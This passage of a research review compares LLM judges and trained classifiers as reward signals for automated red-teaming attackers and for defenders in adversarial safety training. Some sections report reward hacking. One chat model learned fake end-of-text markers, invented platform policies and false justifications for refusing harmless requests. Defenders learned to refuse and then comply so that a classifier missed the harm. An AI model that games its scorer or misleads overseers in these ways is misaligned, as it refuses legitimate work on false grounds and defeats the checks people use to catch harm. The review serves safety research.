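The search guided by Llama Guard 2 alone achieved a perfect score when Llama Guard 2 evaluated it, but scored 22 to 24 points lower when GPT-4 did. The Rainbow Teaming comparison showed the same pattern, and Pala and colleagues likewise suspect that the search overfitted to the classifier.

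The judge's results are less consistent. When GPT-4 scored the attacks, the judge's ASR was 13 points higher than Llama Guard 2's against Llama 3, but three points lower against Llama 2, a difference of only three attacks. The judge's ASR against Llama 2 also fell by 22 points between the two final scorers, so using a judge did not reliably prevent the drop.

One reason may be that all four functions relied on Llama Guard 2, which filtered the candidates and influenced which cells the search worked on. The researchers also took GPT-4's figure from the iteration at which Llama Guard 2's ASR was highest. This choice favours Llama Guard 2's count over GPT-4's in every row.

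The filter's effect can be seen by comparing two baselines that both use the Mistral judge and write one candidate per step. Against Llama 2, adding the filter raised the ASR from 49% to 89% as measured by Llama Guard 2 but lowered it from 92% to 81% as measured by GPT-4. Against Llama 3, the ASR rose from 60% to 92% by Llama Guard 2's count and fell from 90% to 80% by GPT-4's. Llama Guard 2 counts an attack only if the answer violates the category assigned to its cell, whereas GPT-4 counts any unsafe answer. A filter that enforces the category should therefore raise Llama Guard 2's figure much more than GPT-4's, though this does not obviously explain why GPT-4's figure fell.

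Different definitions also account for some of the gap between the two final scorers. GPT-4 often judged responses in the specialised advice category, which includes medical and financial advice, to be safe. In the search guided by Llama Guard 2, GPT-4 counted only 30% of attacks in this category as successful against Llama 2 and 20% against Llama 3. Leaving out the category raises the overall ASR measured by GPT-4 to 83% and 82%, respectively. Most of the gap remains, and without human labels it is unclear how much comes from Llama Guard 2's false alarms and how much from successes that GPT-4 missed.

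The reward model did best overall by GPT-4's count, although it learned from two scorers that each did worse on their own. It was trained on pairwise choices, but it scores one attack at a time, as a classifier does. Its success suggests that fine-tuning alone does not make a scorer easy to exploit. It may also have done well because reward models usually have no maximum score, whereas Llama Guard's probability cannot exceed 1, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

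The ASR, as measured by Llama Guard 2, peaked higher when larger reward models guided the search. The peak was 84% with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, 89% to 90% with two models of between 2 and 3 billion, and 95% with one of 8 billion. This fits the earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. But the four reward models started from different base models, and Llama Guard 2 was also one of the scorers that had produced their labels.

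The paper also reports large time savings, but these are mostly not evidence about the choice of scorer. The search with the reward model took 112 minutes to reach an ASR of 75% as measured by Llama Guard 2, compared with 202 minutes for the filtered baseline. It took 416 minutes to reach 80% as measured by GPT-4, compared with 440 for the baseline. The search with the reward model generated five candidates per step and the baseline generated only one, so the extra candidates could account for the difference.

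### Two classifiers as the reward

An attacker trained on a score can adapt to the scorer's mistakes much more closely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* when they changed the classifier that supplied the reward. They trained their attacker, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, to write each prompt with a probability proportional to the prompt's reward, so that it would keep writing many different attacks, not only the best one.

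The reward is the product of two parts. One is the probability that an ordinary language model gives the prompt, which keeps the text natural. The other comes from the classifier:

exp( (1/β) × average of log p )

where p is the classifier's probability that an answer is toxic, and the average runs over five answers from the target. With the paper's setting of β = 0.1, this is the typical value of p raised to the tenth power. An attacker trained to match this reward would write a prompt that scores 0.9 about 1,000 times as often as an equally natural one that scores 0.45. A classifier that gives high scores to refusals would therefore fill the attacker's output with prompts that draw refusals.

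This happened with a small hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model. The target was Llama 2 7B Chat, and Llama Guard scored the results. The paper prints four of the attacker's prompts. Three ask for ways to harm groups that appear to be invented, and the fourth asks for a video with Nazis in it. Llama 2 clearly refused all four. The hate-speech classifier gave the exchanges scores of 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama Guard gave them 0.02 or less.

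Readers can see from the printed answers that Llama Guard was right about these four, so this case does not depend on trusting the final scorer. But Lee and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They add that attackers trained with two other reinforcement-learning methods hacked the same classifier, with both Llama 2 and Gemma 2B as targets.

The classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, and the refusals repeated some of the prompt's wording. Either the prompt or the repeated wording could have led the classifier to flag the refusals. The researchers kept this classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly, two targets with little or no safety training. Those models rarely refuse, so an attacker would find few refusals that could fool the classifier. A scorer that works on a weak target can therefore fail on a well-defended one, even before the attacker has learned anything about the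 scorer.

With Llama Guard as the reward, the full method reached an attack success rate of 63% against Llama 2 and 85% against Gemma 2B. The paper presents Llama Guard as a remedy for reward hacking, but it also used Llama Guard to measure these rates. One of the printed successes, which Llama Guard scored at 0.85, is an answer about how fake jackets could raise a shop's sales, which many people would not call harmful.

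Another result rules out the simplest way of fooling Llama Guard, which is to write a prompt that triggers it whatever the model answers. An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, wrote nearly the same prompt every time and had an ASR of 98% against Gemma 2B. When the researchers sent its prompts to ten other models, the ASR was 91% against Mistral 7B and zero against the other nine. If the prompt alone had triggered Llama Guard, it would have flagged all ten models, so it must have been reacting to the answers. It could still have been wrong about the answers from Gemma and Mistral.

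Both scorers in this comparison are trained classifiers, but they differ greatly in size and in what they were trained to detect. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of classifier can determine whether training the attacker works. It does not test whether an LLM judge would have done better.

### Four classifiers in a multi-turn attack

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, compared four classifiers as rewards for an attacker that holds a conversation with the target. One part of the attacker chooses an approach for the next turn, and another part writes the message. The basic reward for a turn is

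R(answer) − R(attacker's message)

where R is the classifier's probability that a text is unsafe, given the conversation so far. If the answer scores 0.9 and the message 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If the message is blunt and scores 0.8, the same answer earns only 0.1.

The researchers subtract the second term to make the attacker's messages harder for safety filters to detect. The subtraction should also reduce one kind of reward hacking, in which a classifier flags a refusal only because the request sounded dangerous. The classifier will probably flag that request too, so the two scores largely cancel. The three violent prompts that caused false positives from the hate-speech classifier would probably have scored much lower under this formula. The subtraction does not help when a harmless answer to an innocent-looking message triggers a false positive.

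Using each of the four classifiers in turn as the reward, with the same attacker design, gave ASRs of 75.2%, 75.1%, 69.4% and 62.2%. The paper attributes the final measurement only to an unnamed "judge", which makes the ranking hard to interpret. If the judge was one of the four classifiers, the attacker trained on that classifier had an unfair advantage. If each classifier graded its own attacker, the four figures are not comparable.

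The 13-point spread is probably more than sampling error. The paper's usual test uses five sets of 100 requests, and with 500 requests, each of these ASRs would have a standard error of about two points. Differences between training runs would add further variation. Letting the target see the earlier conversation lowered the attacker's ASR within five attempts by a similar amount, from 75.2% to 62.5%.

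The method also shows a practical reason to use a classifier. To find out which words in a message earned the reward, Belaire and colleagues blank out some of them and score the exchange again. They do this for five tokens (words or parts of words) per message, singly and in pairs, which makes 15 altered versions. They choose five tokens that Llama Guard's attention weights favour, and a hosted judge would not normally reveal those weights.

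The extra scoring added almost no running time, because the classifier produces only one output per version. A judge that wrote out its reasoning would take far longer. Its scores would also need to be very repeatable, because each token's reward is the difference between the scores of two nearly identical texts, and random variation in the judge's scores could easily exceed that difference.

### Judges as the reward for many goals

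A classifier can reward an attacker only for the kinds of harm it was trained to detect. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, researchers at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals for which no classifier exists, such as getting a model to leak data through a web address. They therefore used a judge, which scored the target's answers against a grading rubric that Qwen3 235B wrote for each goal.

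The attacker was Qwen3 8B, trained with GRPO. An attack earned 1 if the judge counted it as a success and 0 if not. Malformed output, from which the program could not extract an attack, earned −0.2. In a group of 16 with one malformed output and no successes, this small penalty gives the malformed output an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. The attacker therefore still learns to format its output properly from such a group, but it learns nothing about how to attack.

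The final measurement used different scorers for two sets of goals. For the goals used in training, Qwen3 235B judged the results with the same kind of rubric as before. For the unfamiliar goals, the researchers used the detectors in Garak, an open-source scanner. These detectors mostly look for fixed patterns in the text and played no part in the training.

| Goals | Final scorer | ASR before training | ASR after training |
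|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Qwen3 235B judge | 34% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar | Garak detectors | 21% | 29% |

A second version of the attacker, trained against Qwen3 8B as the target, reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals. The improvement under a different type of scorer is good evidence that training did more than teach the attacker to raise its judge's scores. But it was much smaller than the 51-point gain on the familiar goals, and because both the goals and the scorer had changed, the table cannot show how much of that larger gain was real.

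The Garak figures also have problems. On some unfamiliar goals, the ASR was zero both before and after training because the program that wrote the attacker's instructions had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else. The researchers also warn that a detector can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, or count an unusual refusal as one.

The study also compared using Qwen3 8B as the judge for every target with using each target as its own judge. Using the target itself generally worked better. This is surprising, because an attack that persuades a model that a request is harmless might also persuade it that the answer is harmless. But the two options were the same when Qwen3 8B was the target, and the other two targets, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B, are both larger than Qwen3 8B. The advantage could therefore come from using a larger judge rather than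 from a model's ability to judge its own answers.

The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking with the judge. In earlier trials, attackers trained on a single goal with a Garak detector as the reward wrote simpler attacks and hacked the reward more often. They credit the improvement to the detailed instructions and the variety of rubrics, since an attacker that must satisfy many rubrics gains little from a trick that works on only one.

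That explanation is plausible, but the number of goals changed along with the scorer. A pattern detector is also easy to fool and much simpler than a trained classifier. Hacking is easier to recognise with a pattern detector, because a reader can see that an answer contains the pattern without the harm. An answer that only appears to satisfy a rubric is harder to spot, and nobody systematically labelled the judge's verdicts.

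### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments isolated the effect of using an LLM judge rather than a trained classifier. A direct test could prompt one base model as a judge and fine-tune a copy of it as a classifier, with both returning a point-wise probability for the same definition of harm. Any difference between the resulting attackers would then come from the fine-tuning. People would need to label answers from both runs, because a judge or classifier might give higher scores to attacks selected by a scorer of its own kind.

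The test would also need several runs with each scorer, because with only one, a lucky run could make a scorer look better than it is. Beutel and colleagues found their training method quite sensitive to choices such as how they shaped the reward, which they note is common in reinforcement learning.

| Experiment | Scorers compared | What else differed | Final measurement | Does it isolate judge against classifier? |
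|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B judge; Llama Guard | Pairwise or point-wise format; size of model | Llama Guard and GPT-4 | No, the format changed too |
| Pala and colleagues | Llama Guard 2; Mistral 7B judge; both in turn; trained reward model | Format; base model | Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 | No, and Llama Guard 2 filtered the candidates in all four versions |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Hate-speech classifier; Llama Guard | Size of model; kind of harm it was trained to detect | Llama Guard | No, both are classifiers |
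| Belaire and colleagues | Four classifiers | Training data and base model of each classifier | A judge that the paper does not name | No, all four are classifiers |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, choice of judge | Qwen3 8B; the target itself | Size of model | Qwen3 235B judge | No, both are judges |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, earlier trials | Judge with rubrics; Garak detector | One goal or many | Researchers' reading of the attacks | No, the detector is not a trained classifier |

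## Experiments that change the scorer while training the defender

A scorer's errors affect attackers and defenders in opposite ways. A false positive rewards an attacker for a failed attack but penalizes a defender for a harmless answer, which trains the defender to refuse too much. A false negative rewards a defender for a harmful answer.

Group-relative training can make false negatives especially damaging. Suppose a defender writes eight answers to one attack, all harmful, and the scorer flags seven. The missed answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training makes the defender more likely to write the kind of harmful answer that the scorer misses. A defender can also exploit the scorer more directly than an attacker can, because it writes the answer being scored.

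The defender's reward has to penalise needless refusal as well as harm. Suppose half the training prompts are harmful, and a response earns 0 if it is harmful and 1 otherwise. A defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that answers every harmless prompt and refuses 95% of the harmful ones averages 0.975. If refusing a harmless prompt also earns 0, the first defender's average drops to 0.5 and the second's stays at 0.975. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, therefore adds a refusal reward to its harmfulness reward, and uses the classifier Qwen3Guard for both. With a reward like this, mistakes about what counts as a refusal can also distort training.

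### How AdvGame rewards each side

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested how the scorer's format affects a defender. Its method, Meta's AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, as separate models. The baseline, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks cannot also be a safe defender.

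Each round starts from a seed, which is a plain request that is either harmful or harmless.

1. The attacker writes two prompts that rephrase the seed.
2. An LLM judge checks whether each prompt is faithful, meaning that it keeps the seed's intent.
3. The defender answers each faithful prompt twice, without seeing the seed.
4. The judge compares the two answers to each prompt. For a harmful seed, the winner is the better deflection, an answer that steers the user towards safe, related information. For a harmless seed, the more compliant answer wins.
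5. The judge compares the winning answers to the two prompts by the opposite standard. For a harmful seed, the attacker's better prompt is the one that drew more compliance. For a harmless seed, it is the one that drew more deflection.
6. Training makes each model more likely to write its winners and less likely to write its losers.

A prompt that is faithful to its seed automatically beats one that isn't. Without this rule, an attacker given a harmful seed could ask for something harmless instead and win when the defender helped.

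The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which computes a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (W − L))

Here W is how much the winner's log-probability has risen since the start of training, L is the same figure for the loser, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when W − L is 0, and 0.31 when W − L reaches 10. The judge affects the loss only by choosing the winner, so grading too generously does no damage as long as the judge ranks the answers correctly.

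Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker only when it makes the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. They rejected the simpler design of rewarding the attacker whenever the defender does badly, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) does use a reversed reward, on the grounds that it stabilises training. An LLM judge grades how badly each answer violates a safety policy, from 1 to 5. The attacker earns (grade − 1)/4, and the defender earns more as the grade falls. Gibberish would probably get a 1, so the attacker would gain nothing from it. The problem Paulus and colleagues describe therefore depends on what the scorer measures. But a grade for violations alone would give the defender the full reward for gibberish, so something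 else has to reward useful answers.

### Pairwise against point-wise judging

In the main experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, the judge was a prompted Qwen2.5 32B. To test the judging format, Paulus and colleagues had the judge grade each answer separately, then used the two grades to pick a winner. They also tested other parts of the method. The table shows the resulting ASRs on three sets of ready-made attacks, with GPT-4o as the final judge of harm. It also shows the defender's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general usefulness.

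| Defender | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| AdvGame with DPO, pairwise judge | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Same, but point-wise judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Same as pairwise, but attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Same as pairwise, but no averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
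| AdvGame with GRPO, point-wise judge | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Point-wise judging roughly doubled the ASR on DAN, tripled it on the other two sets, and made the defender less useful. The judging format mattered more than whether the attacker kept improving, but less than which version of each model wrote the training samples. AdvGame normally uses a running average of recent versions, and ASRs were highest when the researchers used the current version instead.

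During training, both attacker and defender got higher validation rewards with the point-wise judge, although the resulting defender was easier to attack. Paulus and colleagues see this as support for the view that point-wise judging is easier to hack. The higher rewards are not direct evidence of hacking, because the two runs used different judge set-ups. Grading answers separately might also be a less reliable way to rank two similar answers, which could explain the weaker defender. Labelling answers from the training runs could have distinguished hacking from ordinary ranking errors.

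The two formats are also more similar than their names suggest. In the published sample prompt, the pairwise judge grades both answers from 0 to 10, so the main difference is that it grades them side by side. The prompt also has a possible flaw, because a defender trained on these grades would sometimes score higher by leaking a little than by refusing. A plain refusal earns 3 to 5 points, while a deflection that leaks minor operational details can earn 6 or 7.

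The pairwise version's gains also held up against attacks written specifically for the trained defender. Three standard methods that search for new attacks succeeded on 45% to 62% of HarmBench requests before training and on 7% to 25% afterwards.

Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised the rewards, which Paulus and colleagues again consider a possible sign of hacking. A smaller judge may give the same responses higher scores, so the rise alone doesn't show that the defender got worse.

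They also trained the defender with GRPO, using the judge's point-wise grades as the reward. On Qwen2.5 7B, rewards fluctuated sharply, and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined. Showing the judge both answers together made this version safer too, but less useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO produced lower ASRs than DPO on all four sets of adversarial prompts, including 0.3% against 42% on DAN. But ASR doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and GRPO cut compliance with harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks from 98.8% to 45.6%, compared with 69.9% for DPO.

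Paulus and colleagues do not claim that pairwise judging is always better or that GRPO always does worse, and they suggest that better reward design could narrow the gaps. Every run used a prompted LLM judge, so the experiment tests the effects of the judge's format and size but does not compare prompted judges with trained classifiers.

### Judges that reason before they grade

Scorers also differ in whether they write out their reasoning before grading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this in general alignment training, which aimed for good answers to all kinds of requests. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their work on over-optimisation, they replaced human labels with those of a larger model, in this case gpt-oss-120b.

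The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these grades to produce smaller judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a grade immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its grades. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge graded the trained models' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

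| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the reference judge (alpha) | What happened to the reference judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, non-reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Qwen3 14B, non-reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | Rose to very high levels |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | Rose to very high levels |
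| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, without imitating the reference judge | 0.86 | Stayed low despite high rewards |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether the chat models would hack it. The non-reasoning 14B judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the reasoning 4B judge did, yet only training with the 14B judge led to rising rewards while the reference judge's grades collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Penalising the chat model for moving away from its starting point did not prevent it either.

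The models with very high grades had not become more helpful. The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. In one output, which the reference judge gave a 9, the model refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success and cited a platform policy against writing text. It then marked the end of its answer, added a note praising the refusal, and made up the wording of the policy.

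Training with the reasoning judges had therefore taught the chat model a trick that also worked on the reference judge, probably because the small judges had learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the chat model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

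Pairwise judging did not prevent hacking in this study. A non-reasoning pairwise judge led to severe hacking. A model trained with a reasoning pairwise judge learned to insert false end-of-text markers and invent extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as the user's. The trained model scored 86% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Pairwise judging also made training take about six times as long, because the judge had to compare every answer in a group with every other.

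These results weaken the case for pairwise judging as a general remedy, although the experiments included neither a trained attacker nor a reward specifically for safety. In the point-wise runs with reasoning judges, the reference judge's grades rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply. AdvGame's runs stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours, so they may have ended before a comparable trick could emerge. The training methods differ too much to compare step counts directly.

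The trick is especially worrying in a defender because it is a refusal with a false justification. A scorer that accepts such justifications could reward a defender for refusing harmless requests.

The study compares fine-tuned scorers with each other, so it does not compare LLM judges with trained classifiers in the usual sense. The non-reasoning judges are close to classifiers because they were trained on labelled examples and return a grade without writing any text. The only purely prompted judge that supplied rewards was an unmodified Qwen3 4B. The rewards it gave rose quickly, but the reference judge's grades showed only limited improvement in the answers.

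### Making a trained scorer harder to fool

A developer who finds a weakness in a prompted judge can rewrite the prompt. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times to make it catch the invented policies, but it kept missing them. A developer who controls a scorer's weights can also train it on manipulated answers.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this with reward models trained on general human preferences. They altered answers by misspelling or swapping words, by using the model's gradients to choose replacement words, and by inserting unrelated sentences. None of these changes should improve an answer, so they added a penalty to the training loss whenever one raised its score:

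penalty = w × max(0, score of altered answer − score of original)²

If the original scores 1.0 and the altered version scores 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered version scores 0.8, there is no penalty. The experiment combined this penalty with small worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of the text.

The researchers then tested whether up to 512 rounds of edits could make a rejected answer outscore a better one. The success rate fell from 93% to 63% for simple misspellings and word changes, and from 95% to 65% for gradient-guided changes. For attacks that substituted words likely to fit the context, it fell only from 99% to 97%, although the average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference tests hardly changed, going from 63.3% to 62.9%.

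The hardened reward models also produced somewhat better chat models. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and with hardened ones, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers on 1,774 prompts. Gemini preferred the chat model trained with a moderately hardened reward model on about 46% of prompts, and the one trained with the ordinary reward model on 40% to 43%, depending on the training settings. The chat models trained with hardened reward models also stayed closer to their starting point.

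A more strongly hardened reward model did worse than the ordinary one on held-out preference data, but Gemini still judged the chat model trained with it to be better. As with the reasoning judges, a scorer's accuracy on fixed answers did not fully predict how useful it was in training. However, the evidence for this benefit depends on a single LLM judge, and Liu and colleagues showed that such judges can be badly fooled.

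This is the best evidence here for strengthening trained classifiers, but it is indirect. The researchers did not test harm classifiers, and the hardened models faced a chat model optimizing for their scores, not an attacker. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) extends the idea by training the scorer alongside the attacker and the defender. The scorer can then adapt to new attacks, but scores from early and later rounds may not mean the same thing.

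### The nearest comparisons of a judge and a classifier

No published experiment appears to have replaced a prompted judge with a trained classifier in a loop that trains both an attacker and a defender. The nearest one trains only a defender, on a fixed set of prompts. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B with several scorers:

- Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes/no question with a probability and no text. Its user writes the question, so it is closer to a prompted judge than to a harm classifier.
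- GPT-4o-mini, a prompted judge that gives a yes/no verdict.
- WildGuard, a trained classifier that returns a probability.

On harmful prompts, the defender's reward was 1 minus the scorer's probability of harm, or either 0 or 1 if the scorer gave a yes/no verdict. On other prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the defender had refused. The researchers ran each set-up twice, and the table gives both results. OR-Bench-Hard contains safe requests that look harmful, so a refusal there is a mistake.

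| Scorer on harmful prompts | HarmBench ASR | StrongREJECT score | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | 0.018 | 28.7% |
| Jev, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Jev, yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes/no | 6.0%, 7.7% | 0.029, 0.027 | 29.7%, 31.5% |
| WildGuard, probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.046, 0.031 | 59.1%, 19.6% |

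GPT-4o-mini and WildGuard give the clearest comparison of an LLM judge with a trained classifier, and neither came out ahead. Training with either scorer cut the HarmBench ASR to between 4% and 8% but left the StrongREJECT score, where higher means more harmful, slightly above its starting level. The runs also differed in ways other than the choice of scorer. WildGuard returned a probability, while GPT-4o-mini returned a verdict. Refusals were judged by WildGuard in the WildGuard runs and by Jev in the GPT-4o-mini runs.

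Differences between repeat runs make small gaps hard to interpret. Two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward differed by 11 points on HarmBench. AdvGame's pairwise and point-wise defenders differed by 9 points on the same benchmark, with only one result reported for each. The 22-point gap between AdvGame's defenders on WildJailbreak is harder to attribute to chance, but the two studies used different training methods, so their results may not vary by the same amount between runs.

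The two Jev rows compare yes/no rewards with probability rewards from the same scorer. With yes/no rewards, every answer got the same reward in 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, so the defender learned nothing from those groups. With probabilities, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. To see whether the defenders were exploiting the scorer, the researchers checked the training answers with Qwen3Guard. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard called harmful but Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two yes/no runs, and fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in one of the probability runs.

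A check of the WildGuard runs suggests how training can lead a defender to give harmful answers that its scorer misses. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Most of the harmful answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they asked for. This fits the earlier finding by Eiras and colleagues that added refusals can cause WildGuard to misclassify answers. The evidence is limited, because the rise was statistically significant in only one of the two runs, there was no such rise with Qwen3Guard, and no person checked the answers.

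Two annotators checked some answers from the Jev runs, though they often disagreed (kappa 0.21). Of the answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, they considered only 13% harmful, so the automated checks had greatly overstated the problem. Among the 10 confidently passed answers whose final human label was harmful, GPT-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. On a separate test set, Lee and colleagues found that WildGuard missed 16 of 30 harmful answers that Jev had missed. Adding a scorer of the other kind may therefore do little to catch the harmful answers that the first one misses.

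Another option is to keep both kinds of scorer out of the reward. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, argue that a reward from a judge brings the judge's errors into training. They had the defender assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. Each training conversation was based on a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple program could reward the correct decision.

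The paper compares this rule with a reward from the HarmBench classifier, which it calls an LLM judge. GPT-5-mini measured how often the defender answered safely across five sets of multi-turn attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average safe-answer rate was 90.4% with the rule and 92.9% with the classifier. On Qwen3 8B, it was 93.4% with the rule and 87.6% with the classifier. The classifier version also let the defender choose to redirect the user safely, so the reward was not the only difference.

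The rule has a weakness too. It checks only the decision and whether a reply exists, so it would miss a defender that writes "refuse" and then gives a harmful answer. Ma and colleagues argue that this would have shown up as a lower rate of safe answers. But their attacks followed fixed scripts, so no attacker could learn to provoke this behavior.

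## Adversarial training systems that use a single kind of scorer

Several adversarial training systems take their reward only from trained classifiers or only from LLM judges. Comparing these systems gives weaker evidence about the scorer's effect than changing the scorer within one system, because their models, training data and budgets also differ. Even the figures for a single system vary widely. Three research groups have published results for Qwen2.5 7B trained with Self-RedTeam, which trains one model as both attacker and defender.

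| Who measured | DAN ASR before and after training | WildJailbreak ASR before and after training | XSTest compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of Self-RedTeam | 39.0%, 22.2% | 86.4%, 48.9% | 96.0% |
| Developers of MAGIC | 32.7%, 32.3% | 70.1%, 44.2% | 90.4% |
| Developers of AdvGame | 36.3%, 36.6% | 69.6%, 41.1% | 82.8% |

XSTest contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and compliance is the share of these prompts that the model answers. The first row comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the second group's results, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* reprints the third group's post-training results.

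On DAN, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 17 points in its developers' tests and had almost no effect in the other two sets of tests. The groups used different scorers, and their training runs may also have differed. A 10-point gap between systems from two papers is therefore no evidence that one had a better scorer.

### Trained classifiers as the reward

Self-RedTeam's reward comes from WildGuard, which labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Half of the seed requests are harmless. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a prompt labelled harmful or answering one labelled harmless, and loses that amount if it does the opposite. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed.

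A wrong label on the prompt can cancel out a correct label on the answer. Suppose both amounts are 1, and the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it harmless. The defender earns 1 − 1 = 0 if it refuses and −1 + 1 = 0 if it gives a harmful answer, so the reward does not favour refusing. The attacker also loses reward when the label on its prompt differs from the label on the seed. This penalty discourages it from changing the request, but also from using disguises that make WildGuard mislabel the prompt, which may be the ones a defender most needs to train on.

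The researchers prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt will score at least zero. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get that score by refusing. The guarantee covers only the score, so the defender can still give a harmful answer at equilibrium if the scorer rates that answer above zero.

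Part of the gain also appeared with scorers that were not used in training. With the HarmBench classifier as the final scorer, the attack success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's answers, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The rate for AutoDAN, another automated attack, fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. The rate for a multi-turn attack scored by GPT-4o fell only from 88% to 80%.

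The researchers also trained a defender with Qwen3Guard as the reward and tested it with WildGuard. It did better than the original on eight of 11 measures, so its gains cannot come from exploiting WildGuard directly. They argue that the DAN and XSTest benchmarks do not depend on any classifier because they come with their own labels. This argument is weaker because the labels describe the prompts, and a scorer still has to judge the answers. When MAGIC's developers re-scored Self-RedTeam's answers to DAN, the attack success rate was 31.0% with WildGuard and 28.3% with GPT-4o.

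Yu and colleagues' system, DACE, trains a separate attacker and defender with GRPO. Qwen3Guard supplies the reward, and answers it labels "controversial" count as harmful. The attacker gets a bonus for attacks in the emptier cells of a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 attack styles. The defender also trains on past successful attacks.

Yu and colleagues scored the trained defender with two models that had not supplied its training reward. The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks, with Qwen2.5 7B as the starting model. The figures for the other defenders come from MAGIC's developers, who used the same tests.

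| Defender | Scored by Qwen3Guard | Scored by WildGuard | Scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

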